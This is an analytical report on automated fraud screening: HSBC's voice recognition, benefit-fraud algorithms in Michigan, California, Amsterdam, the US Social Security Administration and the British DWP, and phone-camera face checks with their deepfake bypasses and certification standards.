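The BBC (2017) reported an experiment of this sort on May 19, 2017. Dan Simmons, a reporter for its technology programme *Click*, opened an HSBC account and enrolled in Voice ID. His twin brother Joe then telephoned the bank, gave Dan's account details and date of birth, and imitated his voice saying the password sentence. The brothers are not identical twins, although Computer Weekly's *HSBC voice authentication tricked by twins* called them identical. The system rejected Joe seven times and accepted him on the eighth attempt.

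Once inside the account, the reporter's twin could see the balances and recent transactions, and the system offered to let him transfer money between accounts. He could not withdraw any, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. The number of attempts the system allowed alarmed the brothers most. A *Click* researcher deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes, and the system still let him try again. Digital Journal's *Bank's voice recognition system fooled by user's twin* explained that HSBC asked for more information after two failures, but a caller could hang up and start again.

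HSBC replied that Voice ID was "a very secure method of authenticating customers". A spokesman said that twins do have similar voiceprints, but that the technology had significantly reduced fraud and had proven more secure than PINs, passwords and memorable phrases. The bank would not comment on how secure the system had been since its introduction. It first promised to review the settings, then said it had changed them and would block users after three attempts, according to International Business Times' *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother* (2017).

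Joe got in once in eight tries, which is very roughly a success rate of 12.5% per try. If the tries were independent, a caller like him would get in at least once in eight attempts with probability 1 − 0.875⁸, or 66%. The patch, a limit of three attempts, would reduce that to 33%, while allowing twenty would raise it to 93%. These numbers come from a single pair of brothers, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If Joe was getting better with practice, a limit of three would have stopped him more often than calculated here, unless he had practised beforehand with a recording of Dan. A limit can also lock out a genuine customer with a bad line, and anyone who knows the account details can use up the attempts on purpose.

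HSBC's comparison with PINs can be true on average and still false for some customers. Three random guesses at a four-digit PIN succeed 0.03% of the time, so a PIN was much safer than voice recognition against a brother who didn't know it, though less safe against a gang with a list of stolen PINs. Nuance, the vendor, knew that voice recognition was weaker against relatives. It told Computerworld the following year that false acceptance was "much higher" for a relative of the same sex and a similar age than for a random stranger, and higher again for a twin. Many bank customers have a sibling, though few have a twin. In disputes over phantom withdrawals, British banks had often suggested that a relative had taken the money, yet some relatives could pass the voice check.

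The experiment was also a mild test, because Joe used no software or recording and had to imitate only one sentence. The publicity did little harm to Voice ID, which had half a million users in May 2017, more than two million by March 2020 and more than 2.8 million active users by May 2021.

### The £249 million

On May 4, HSBC UK (2021) announced that Voice ID had prevented almost £249 million of attempted fraud in the past year. The bank said fraudsters could steal or guess personal information, "but they can't replicate someone's voice". Since its launch, the system had identified over 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected more than £981 million of customers' money.

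HSBC did not explain how it had counted, and its totals are hard to reconcile. Fourteen months earlier, HSBC UK (2020) had claimed almost £400 million for 2019 alone and £395 million for the whole period since 2016. That leaves nothing for the years before 2019, even though the bank identified about 12,000 fraudulent calls in those years. The total then grew by £586 million between the two announcements. Only £249 million of this came from the last year, so the other £337 million would have to come from a few months in early 2020. A change in method could explain the jump, but the bank did not mention one.

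HSBC's figures also look too big. In 2020, according to UK Finance, all British banks stopped £58 million of attempted telephone banking fraud and lost £16.1 million. HSBC's claim is more than four times that £58 million, though the two years only partly overlap. Its £400 million for 2019 exceeds the £268.8 million that, according to CTMfile, the whole industry reported stopping across internet, telephone and mobile banking.

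HSBC identified just over 17,000 fraudulent calls in 2019, so its claim works out at around £23,500 per call. The average successful telephone banking fraud in Britain that year took about £2,100. HSBC may have added up all the money in the accounts that the callers were trying to reach. This would fit its phrase about customers' money "protected", but it would greatly overstate what the thieves would have taken. HSBC might also have counted the same account again each time a fraudster called about it.

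Some of the credit belongs to a second use of the software, in which HSBC compared callers in the background with a library of fraudsters' voiceprints. Checking a caller against the customer's own voiceprint can expose an impostor, but this watchlist can link a caller to earlier calls about other people's accounts. It can therefore catch a repeat offender who answers every security question correctly. The Australian Taxation Office likewise makes voiceprints in some cases of suspected unauthorised access.

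A watchlist needs a much stricter threshold than an ordinary check because each call involves thousands of comparisons. Suppose the list holds 5,000 voices and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. About 39% of honest callers would then match somebody on the list. At one error in ten million comparisons, one honest caller in 2,000 would match, which would still mean about 4,400 false alarms across the 8.75 million verifications HSBC made in 2019. HSBC did not say how it had confirmed that its 17,000 calls were fraudulent. The list also does not help against a fraudster's first call, or against a good voice clone, which resembles the customer and nobody on the list.

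Banks' actual losses are better evidence for Voice ID. British losses from telephone banking fraud halved between 2015 and 2020, from £32.3 million to £16.1 million, while several large banks were introducing voice checks. Voice recognition may have contributed to the fall. But thieves can change channels, and in 2020 losses from internet banking fraud rose by 43% while telephone losses fell by 32%. HSBC's own trend is ambiguous because the bank said in one part of the 2021 announcement that attempted fraud had halved and in another that reported fraud had. Fewer attempts may mean that criminals have given up on the telephone, while fewer reports may mean that they are succeeding less often. In 2020 the bank had presented a doubling of attempts as a sign that the system was working, so it is unclear what change in the figures it would have accepted as evidence that the system was failing.

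A total of prevented fraud does not show how much fraud the system missed. If Voice ID stopped 17,000 impostors, HSBC would have made the same announcement whether the system was very good and admitted only 100 others, or missed half of all impostors and admitted another 17,000. The bank would have learned about many of the missed cases later, when customers complained. UK Finance estimated that British banks fully refunded customers in over 98% of unauthorised fraud cases in 2019, so these losses appeared in HSBC's own accounts.

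That gave HSBC a stronger reason than the tax office to look for impostors. If each of its 8.75 million verifications in 2019 saved 40 seconds, as in Australia, and an agent cost £20 an hour, the bank would have saved about £1.9 million. About 900 additional frauds of average size would have cancelled that saving. HSBC must have known how much it was refunding to customers whose accounts an impostor had entered by voice, and how that compared with refunds to customers who still used security questions, but it published neither figure.

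## Automated fraud screening of benefit claims, 2013 to 2026

A bank records a loss when it refunds a victim of fraud, but a benefit agency records none when it wrongly accuses an honest claimant. The agency may even record a saving, because it has stopped a payment or collected a fine. Fraud screens at five agencies made mistakes about honest people between 2013 and 2026, and the agencies took from a month to several years to respond.

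### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which replaced an old mainframe and let the agency process claims with fewer staff. It determined whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

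In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how MiDAS worked. The software compared what claimants had declared with what employers reported. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire, and if no answer arrived within ten days it entered a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the file. Many people had stopped claiming by the time the questionnaire was sent and no longer checked their online accounts. The software also averaged earnings over a quarter, so someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven would appear to have been earning $462 a week while claiming.

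The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the money went into the Michigan agency's own contingency fund. The agency could therefore make money from a false accusation, whereas a bank that refunds nobody only avoids a loss.

Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state rechecked some of them it found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a number of victims that would fit a recheck of about 22,000 cases. The state auditor had already found in February 2016 that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. Appeals alone are a poor measure of the error rate, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones, but the recheck found almost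 the same rate.

Fraud flags that are right 7% of the time can still help investigators decide which files to open. But Michigan had no investigators at this point in the process, so the 93% of flags that were wrong led straight to penalties.

In the fall of 2015, two years after the system's launch, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said its employees would start double-checking the system's fraud findings. It then spent years reviewing old cases. By May 2017 it had paid $722,093 in refunds, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases, and in many reversed cases it had never collected the penalty. In 5% of the reversals, the agency had not overpaid the claimant.

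Compensation took even longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million.

MiDAS's automatic fraud findings lasted less than two years, but much of the software stayed in use. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed most of them, partly through rules established in MiDAS. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) still listed replacing the "antiquated" system, then in its eleventh year, as a future reform.

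### California's New Year's Eve suspensions

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) at first did too little to screen out fraud. During the pandemic it paid a new federal benefit, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, to self-employed people who had lost work. *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reports that a federal inspector general warned the EDD in May 2020 to expect at least $1.2 billion in fraud, but that some key defences were not in place until September and October. The California State Auditor reported the department's estimate that it had been unprepared to stop about $810 million of fraudulent claims in prisoners' names.

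The Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), which advises California's legislature on budgets, pointed out that the federal government paid for all of these benefits, nearly $45 billion by January 2021. The state therefore bore none of the direct loss from fraud. This may help explain the slow start, although the department also faced a surge in claims, with 2.9 million new ones in March and April 2020 alone.

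EDD's first large correction was to have Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards because of fraud concerns. The auditor found that EDD had no plan for unfreezing the cards of legitimate claimants and did not fully know which accounts it had frozen.

In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired Thomson Reuters to check old claims for fraud, citing crime rings at home and abroad. EDD described the checks as industry-standard in its reply to the California State Auditor. Thomson Reuters assigned a "fraud score" to claims that predated October 2020, when EDD introduced ID.me, an automated identity check. EDD screened nearly 10 million claims in all. ABC10 reported that on New Year's Eve it suspended 1.4 million accounts and required their owners to verify their identities again. The Legislative Analyst's Office, in *The 2022-23 Budget*, put the number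 of suspended claims at 1.1 million. It said that at least 600,000 of them were legitimate and that nobody received advance notice.

On those figures, no more than 45% of the flags were correct. The true share may be lower, since some of the other 500,000 claimants may have been genuine but failed the identity check or gave up. That share is still far better than in Michigan. Even so, the screen flagged at least 6% of honest claims (600,000 of at most 9.5 million). By then criminals also had much of the money. The screen could stop further payments on old claims but could not recover past ones.

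Verifying so many people at once caused more delays, and EDD extended its deadline to 30 days. Many claimants had gone a month without money when the Legislative Analyst's Office questioned the suspensions in late January. In 2022 the office advised legislators to reject future contracts with Pondera, the Thomson Reuters business that supplied the software. InsuranceNewsNet's *Auditor slams California unemployment agency, calls it 'high-risk' due to pandemic-era fraud* quotes the office's finding that the programs had harmed "several hundred thousand unemployed workers with legitimate claims" and reports its view that they were unlikely to be useful now that identity verification was automatic.

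EDD had also bought Pondera's product once before. It received a federal grant for the software in 2013 and dropped it in 2016 because it cost about $2 million a year, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024), a partisan document that cites a local television station. That annual cost is small compared with $810 million, but the timeline does not establish that the old software would have caught the prisoners' claims.

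### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair screen

Amsterdam's Smart Check algorithm was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch state's earlier scandals, in which biased software had harmed innocent people. According to *Trouw*, in an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the aim was to keep vulnerable citizens out of trouble rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, hoped it would make the system more efficient and less biased, according to another investigation that the Pulitzer Center supported.

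Developers trained Amsterdam's model on historical cases, using 15 data points about each applicant, and an employee was to check every application it flagged, according to the city's register of algorithms. The city also tested for bias by age, nationality and country of birth. Other agencies had done far less to test for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias.

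An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, so the team reweighted the training data. In a common form of this method, each past case gets a weight that removes the statistical link between group and outcome:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the outcome) / share of cases with both

In an invented example, a city has 1,000 past investigations. Of 400 foreign applicants, 200 had faulty claims, and of 600 Dutch applicants, 180 did, so the overall rate is 38%. A foreign applicant with a faulty claim gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.38 / 0.2 = 0.76, and a Dutch one gets about 1.27. After weighting, both groups have a rate of 38%, and a model trained on these data is less likely to treat foreign nationality, or anything correlated with it, as a warning sign.

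Balancing the old files corrects them only for the characteristics someone chose to balance. New applicants may differ from old ones. The old files are also not a random sample, because caseworkers chose whom to investigate, and nobody knows how many faulty claims they would have found among the people they did not investigate.

When Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023, the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also did not reduce the number of investigations as the city had hoped, according to Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025). They report that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, was astonished to hear that it planned to score every welfare applicant.

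The alderman responsible decided to end the pilot. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city council agreed on April 17, 2024, after an extra technical session in March. The process took about a year from live test to withdrawal. Withdrawal was probably easier because the city had called the system a pilot and caseworkers were still doing the job it was supposed to improve, so nothing had to be replaced.

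### Social Security's three-day hold

In the United States, the Social Security Administration (2025) announced that from April 14, 2025 it would check telephone claims for suspicious patterns and anomalies in a person's account. Anyone it flagged would have to prove their identity in person. The agency said the check would protect beneficiaries and allow people to complete every type of claim by phone. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the policy followed weeks in which Elon Musk, President Trump and Vice President Vance repeated false statements about the extent of Social Security fraud.

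Social Security Administration (SSA) staff had to hold each telephone claim for up to three business days while software checked it for fraud. The hold first applied to all telephone claims, but the agency exempted disability claims after internal objections. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) first reported that, of more than 110,000 claims, the software flagged under 1% as potentially fraudulent and two as having a high probability of fraud.

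In a memo of May 9, 2025, Stephen Evangelista, the Social Security Administration's deputy commissioner for operations, wrote that none of the flagged cases had so far turned out to have a high probability of fraud. The hold had reduced field offices' ability to process retirement claims on time by 25%, when new retirement claims were at a record high, and he recommended ending it. The form records a decision on May 15, and the hold ended that Saturday, 33 days after it began. The agency released the memo seven months after he wrote it, following a freedom of information request and a lawsuit (Social Security Administration, 2025).

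If all 110,000 claims waited the full three days, the agency imposed 330,000 days of delay and found at most two likely frauds. There was probably little fraud to find, since improper payments of every kind, including the agency's own mistakes, make up only 0.3% of old-age, survivor and disability insurance payments. The software could also have missed some cases.

The agency patched this control instead of withdrawing it. Evangelista proposed refining the algorithm to flag only the claims most likely to be fraudulent, and sending cases flagged after a decision to a specialist unit. A separate check on telephone requests to change bank details also stayed in place.

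Social Security reacted much faster than Michigan, and a plausible reason is that the harm showed up in a number its own managers watched. Holding every claim lengthens the queue within days, even if nobody complains. If the software had held only the thousand or so flagged claims, the average processing time would hardly have changed.

### The British screen that stayed

In Britain, new claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance, a loan to cover the weeks before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to meet every applicant in person before paying an advance. After it allowed online applications, the National Audit Office counted 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Since May 2022 the department has used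 a machine learning model to help stop such claims, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model, trained on the outcomes of earlier requests, to estimate the probability that a request for a Universal Credit advance is fraudulent. The model sends the riskiest requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The department's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in a public register of algorithms, describes a sensible precaution against staff simply deferring to the model: the employee sees no risk rating, is not told that the model chose the case, and also receives some requests from a control group.

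Outsiders learned about the model's errors slowly. The department at first refused to publish its trial results because fraudsters could use them, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis became public when the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its analysis, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

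It did so in July 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups by how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely staff were to refuse a referred request in the year to March 2025. The last column below adds an estimate of how often each group's requests were referred and then paid, which is the best available sign of a needless referral. The estimate assumes that staff refused 20% of the referrals in the comparison group.

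| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that staff refuse a referred request | Relative chance of referral followed by payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.58 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.09 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.29 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
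| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

(People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred as the 35 to 44 group, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

The department treats a result as good if both measures move in the same direction, regardless of how far each moves. By that test the model did badly for older people and foreigners, and well for couples. The model referred couples less often than single people, but its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be right, so couples and single people had nearly the same chance of a needless referral.

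Whether the model is fair to foreign applicants depends on how fairness is defined. Staff refused referred requests from foreign and British applicants at about the same rate, so a referral was equally good evidence against an applicant from either group. But foreign applicants were more than twice as likely as British applicants to be referred and then paid. These findings can both be true if the model finds more fraud among requests that claim a foreign nationality, and the department stresses that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Even then, honest foreign applicants who are referred have to wait because of what those fraudsters wrote in their requests.

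The department kept the model and promised to retrain it. It argued that it could not ignore fraud and that checking every applicant's evidence would delay everyone. It added that a person makes every decision, and that requests the model refers and staff then approve take a median of one day longer. It also said the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random control sample.

To arrive at 2.9, the department must have weighted the control sample to resemble all requests, or done something else that it did not explain. The sample mixed high-risk and low-risk requests in equal numbers. If staff refused a share *h* of the high-risk half and *l* of the low-risk half, the plain average would be (*h* + *l*)/2, and *h* could never be more than twice that. If 2.9 is the improvement over picking requests at random, the share of referrals that were right depends on how common fraud is. The department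 estimated fraud and error on advances at between nothing and £60 million out of £800 million, or at most 7.5%. About 22% of referrals would be right at the top of that range, and 11% in the middle.

The savings have been small. Trendall reports that the department's top official told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 refused requests. That is about £700 a request, not far above the average advance of £570, so the total seems to count every refusal as a fraud prevented. The official credited the department's wider improvements with preventing far more. The department would not say whether the model had recovered its cost.

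In 2026 the screen remained in use. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July. In August the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry without further action. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that officials had shown the IMA classified information and that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the most direct kind of discrimination, but a model can still refer foreigners more often through other details they tend to share, so it doesn't explain the 2.27 in the table.

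The department then looked for a wider use of the technology. By November it was testing an AI model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Why false accusations stay hidden

Fraud that a screen misses can turn up later, when a prisoner's name appears on a claim or someone reports that their identity was stolen. A false accusation usually comes to light only if the accused proves it wrong. They have to learn of the accusation, understand it, find evidence and reply before a deadline, often while they have no income.

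Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. Claimants in California could phone to ask what had happened, but less than 1% of callers reached a member of staff, according to KQED's *Why are California unemployment checks so hard to get*. British applicants can appeal if they are refused an advance, but the employee who refuses it doesn't know whether the model was involved, so the applicant is unlikely to find out either.

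The effect on an agency's statistics can be large. In the earlier example, 49,500 of the 58,500 flags are wrong. If a tenth of the honest people contest the flag and 80% of those win, the agency reverses 3,960 decisions. Its records then show that 6.8% of flags were mistaken, when the true figure is 85%, and a manager who looked at them would conclude that the screen was working.

Agencies also tend to treat a failure to respond as evidence of fraud, and MiDAS did so automatically. At Social Security, up to 72% of people whose bank changes failed the telephone check didn't resubmit them, and a spokesperson called this "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate". It could equally mean that honest people gave up or kept their old bank account, in which case a more burdensome procedure for clearing one's name would appear to prevent more fraud. The agency nevertheless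 claimed $19.9 million in savings from these tools.

Human review can hide mistakes in the same way. The British department counts a referral as correct if staff then refuse the request, so the model is credited with a success when it refers an honest applicant who is refused for lacking the right document. That refusal may then be used to train the next version, because the training data consists of past outcomes. Nothing published about the screen shows how often staff refuse honest applicants.

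Agencies also hold back some information and never collect other information. California's department told legislators it had disqualified or denied 705,000 claims, while the Legislative Analyst's Office counted at least 3.4 million. The department said it had interpreted the reporting requirement differently. Britain's department could test its model only for age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered optional questions about ethnicity and other protected characteristics. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

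In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It stated that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This could be literally true, since the advances model refers requests to staff who decide on payment.

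Some of this secrecy is justified, because a fraudster who knows which details raise the score can change them. But publishing the share of referrals that turn out to be wrong would tell fraudsters very little. An agency could measure that share by having staff with no stake in the result fully investigate a few hundred randomly chosen flagged cases, including those in which the claimant never replied. With 400 cases, it would know the rate to within about five percentage points. Michigan found its 93% error rate through a broadly similar recheck, after it had sent out the penalties.

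### Large losses and slow clerks

The agencies reply, correctly, that they lose enormous sums to fraud. Britain overpaid an estimated £6.8 billion in benefits through fraud in the year to March 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). In Michigan, auditors estimated that the agency paid $10.2 billion in pandemic benefits to ineligible or potentially ineligible people, Bridge Michigan reported. WCMU (2024) reported that some of that money went to people who were dead or in prison.

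However, whether a particular screen is justified depends on how much more fraud the agency stops with it than without it, not on the total lost to fraud. The British advances model saves at most about £1.6 million a year, roughly a four-thousandth of the £6.8 billion. Michigan's years of harsh automatic findings did not prepare it well for 2020, when different people committed fraud using different methods.

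The agencies are also right that clerks make mistakes. British officials overpaid claimants by £1.1 billion in 2025-26 through their own errors and underpaid them by £1.2 billion. Officials also record some of their own errors as the claimant's. Since 2018-19, the auditor has complained that the department blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits, although its own records show what those benefits are. Manual work is slow, too. California's backlog peaked at 1.7 million delayed claims in September 2020.

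A fair comparison is between a screen and its realistic alternative, usually a face-to-face check for everyone or a random check of a few. The British model does reasonably well by that standard. If 22% of its referrals are right, 2,300 refusals a year imply about 10,600 referrals, so some 8,300 people wait an extra day or so unnecessarily. Under the old process, all 1.4 million would have needed an appointment. The benefit is small, but so is the burden on each honest person, provided that staff rarely refuse genuine requests. Nobody has published how often they do.

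California's case for suspending payments before verifying identities was much weaker. The department could have written to the 1.1 million claimants and kept paying them for a month while they verified their identities. At most 500,000 of them were fraudsters, so this would have cost at most 500,000 months of benefit. Suspending everyone instead withheld payments from at least 600,000 genuine claimants, many of them for a month or more. Stolen payments usually can't be recovered, whereas the department could pay genuine claimants their arrears later. But these claimants had lost their work, and the arrears would come too late for rent due during the suspension.

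## Face checks by phone camera, 2018 to 2026

When California suspended benefit claims on New Year's Eve 2020, claimants had to prove their identity to a private company, ID.me, usually by photographing an identity document and then their own face. A Chinese tax platform was already identifying people by phone camera. Governments elsewhere later required face scans for large bank transfers, or accepted them as one way to get access to adult material online. Criminals got past several of these checks, as did people who pointed the phone at a video game instead of their face. A bank can choose to stop using voice recognition, but where the law requires a face scan, it must either improve a scan that accepts fakes or tolerate the fakes.

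### Two tests of one video

The check starts when the user photographs a passport or identity card. The software reads the name and finds the portrait. If the document has a chip the phone can read, the software can also obtain a copy of the portrait signed by the issuing government (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026, *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*). This makes a doctored photograph much harder to pass off, but a stolen passport would still pass as genuine. The user then takes a selfie or a short video. The software compares the face with the portrait, and a liveness test looks for signs that a real person is present, sometimes after asking the user to blink or turn their head.

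Banks call this "electronic know your customer", after their legal duty to identify the people they deal with. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) reduces it to two conditions:

accept if (face in the video matches the document) and (video passes the liveness test)

Requiring a fake to pass two tests adds less security than it appears to, because both tests examine the same video. The paper considers an attacker who has a document with the victim's photograph and software that animates the victim's face in real time. The face matches because the software built it from the photograph, and it blinks on request because the attacker blinks. Suppose each test alone stops 90% of fakes. Then 1% get through if the tests fail independently, but 10% get through if the same fakes fool both.

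Penn State's *Deepfakes expose vulnerabilities in certain facial recognition technology* reported that systems relying on one kind of liveness test were highly vulnerable to deepfakes. Rantahalvari and colleagues cite work in which a face animated from a single photograph got past representative commercial products.

An attacker can show false video to the camera, which is a presentation attack, or bypass the camera and feed the video directly to the software, which is an injection attack. On a computer, the attacker may inject video through a virtual camera, software that other programs treat as an ordinary webcam. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes checking for such software as a second layer alongside liveness detection. Its detector does not examine the picture, so a more convincing face does not help the attacker get past it.

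A phone's motion sensors can also provide evidence that a selfie is genuine, because a person taking one moves the phone slightly. Rantahalvari and colleagues collected 375 recordings of this movement from 30 people and tested whether software could tell them from 35 simulated attacks. One method rejected no genuine users but missed 43.8% of the simulated attacks. Another missed 32% and rejected 2.37% of genuine users. Both caught every case in which the phone lay still on a table or mount. The motion test requires no effort from users, so it may be worth using even with a modest detection rate. However, it can't stop a criminal who holds the phone normally while the software receives a false video, an attack the researchers explicitly excluded from their tests.

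### Half a billion yuan of invoices

Criminals in Shanghai had used that kind of attack years earlier. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, two men named Wu and Zhou had operated since 2018, and prosecutors in the city's Hongkou district announced the case in January 2021. Their group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on the black market and made the photographs into videos of faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. A modified phone sent these videos to the government's identity check in place of its camera picture, and one suspect said the system accepted them as a person in front of the camera.

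The group's shell company could then issue tax invoices, which the Chinese authorities use to track payments and which a dishonest business can buy to claim costs it never had. The false invoices had a total face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). The government would have lost only a fraction of that amount in tax, and the prosecutors' published account does not include a figure for the loss.

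The liveness test offered little protection here because it checked for a few predictable movements, which the group could prepare beforehand, and could not tell whether the video came from the phone's camera. *Hitting back at hack attacks* (2023), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reports that the fraud lasted two years. As with the voice checks, the system's own records would not have revealed the problem.

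At a press conference, the Hongkou prosecutors said the people involved had also used the same method to help others defeat apps for government services, security, payments and everyday shopping, according to Yuan's (2021) report for a Shanghai newspaper, *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*. Those involved were prosecuted for infringing citizens' personal information.

Much of the response dealt with the supply of photographs. ID Tech's *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics* blamed lax data security and data protection laws that had lagged far behind the technology. China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, and Hongkou's prosecutors brought public-interest cases over leaked data. Such measures can make stolen photographs scarcer, but they can't recall those already on the market or fix a check that accepts a prepared video.

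The technical repair took longer. In May 2024, Zhang presented a project against injected deepfakes on behalf of IIFAA, an alliance that Ant Group, Huawei and other Chinese companies founded in 2015 (*安全摄像头的探索与实践*, "Secure cameras: exploration and practice", Zhang 2024). A secure camera protects the path between the lens and the app, so that other software on the phone cannot replace the picture undetected. Phone makers have to cooperate, and old phones stay in use for years. IIFAA was well placed to try because its existing technology was on more than 1.6 billion devices.

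Meanwhile, Chinese companies kept using face checks, and criminals kept getting past some of them. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes the conviction of a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to enter 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, or about 700 yuan per victim, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. He may have stolen so little because the platform's other controls worked or because he was caught early. Either way, the loss would have been too small to make the platform abandon the check.

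### What a certificate covers

A bank that wants to buy a better face check will usually ask whether the product has passed a recognised test. The main standard is ISO/IEC 30107-3, which sets out how to test defences against presentation attacks. A laboratory presents fakes to the system and reports two error rates, which Busch (2024), in *ISO/IEC 30107*, defines along these lines:

- attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = the share of fakes of one type that the system classes as genuine
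- bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = the share of genuine presentations that the system classes as fakes

Testers calculate the first rate separately for each type of fake because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a product never accepts printed photographs, replayed videos or paper masks but accepts 40% of silicone masks, its average over the four types is only 10%, but an attacker will choose the silicone mask.

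Vendors often advertise that they have passed "level 1" or "level 2" of the standard. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, itself a vendor's page, points out that the standard has no levels. The levels belong to the test programme of iBeta, a laboratory. A buyer who knows only the level still needs the two error rates and the list of fakes.

Even if a laboratory presents 150 masks of one type and the system rejects all of them, the buyer can be 95% confident only that the system would accept fewer than about 2% of similar masks. The test does not show how the system would handle a new kind of mask, or how it would perform after its maker has adjusted the threshold to reduce customer complaints.

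The larger gap is the standard's scope. ISO (2023) covers only attacks that take place at the capture device during presentation, and it excludes assessment of the whole system's security. The Shanghai videos were never shown to a camera, so a product could have had an error rate of zero in every test under this standard and still accepted them.

European standards writers addressed injection separately. CEN, the European standards body, published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), or CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024, about six years after the Shanghai fraud began. CEN approved it for provisional use and initially limited its validity to three years. A new version followed in February 2026. The specification gives guidance on detecting forged material and planning tests, and it includes tests with genuine users, according to SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection*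 (2026). Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that international standards writers are using the European text as the starting point for ISO/IEC 25456.

Rantahalvari and colleagues explain that ETSI TS 119 461, the European standard for proving identity to providers of services such as electronic signatures, now requires independent tests of injection defences under the CEN/TS 18099 specification. A supplier that wants to sell identity checks to these providers can no longer rely on a presentation-attack certificate alone.

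| | ISO/IEC 30107-3 | CEN/TS 18099 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake shown to the camera | Tested | Not tested |
| False video fed in behind the camera | Not tested | Tested |
| Genuine users wrongly rejected | Measured | Measured |
| Cryptographic hardware, such as a secure chip | Not assessed | Not assessed |
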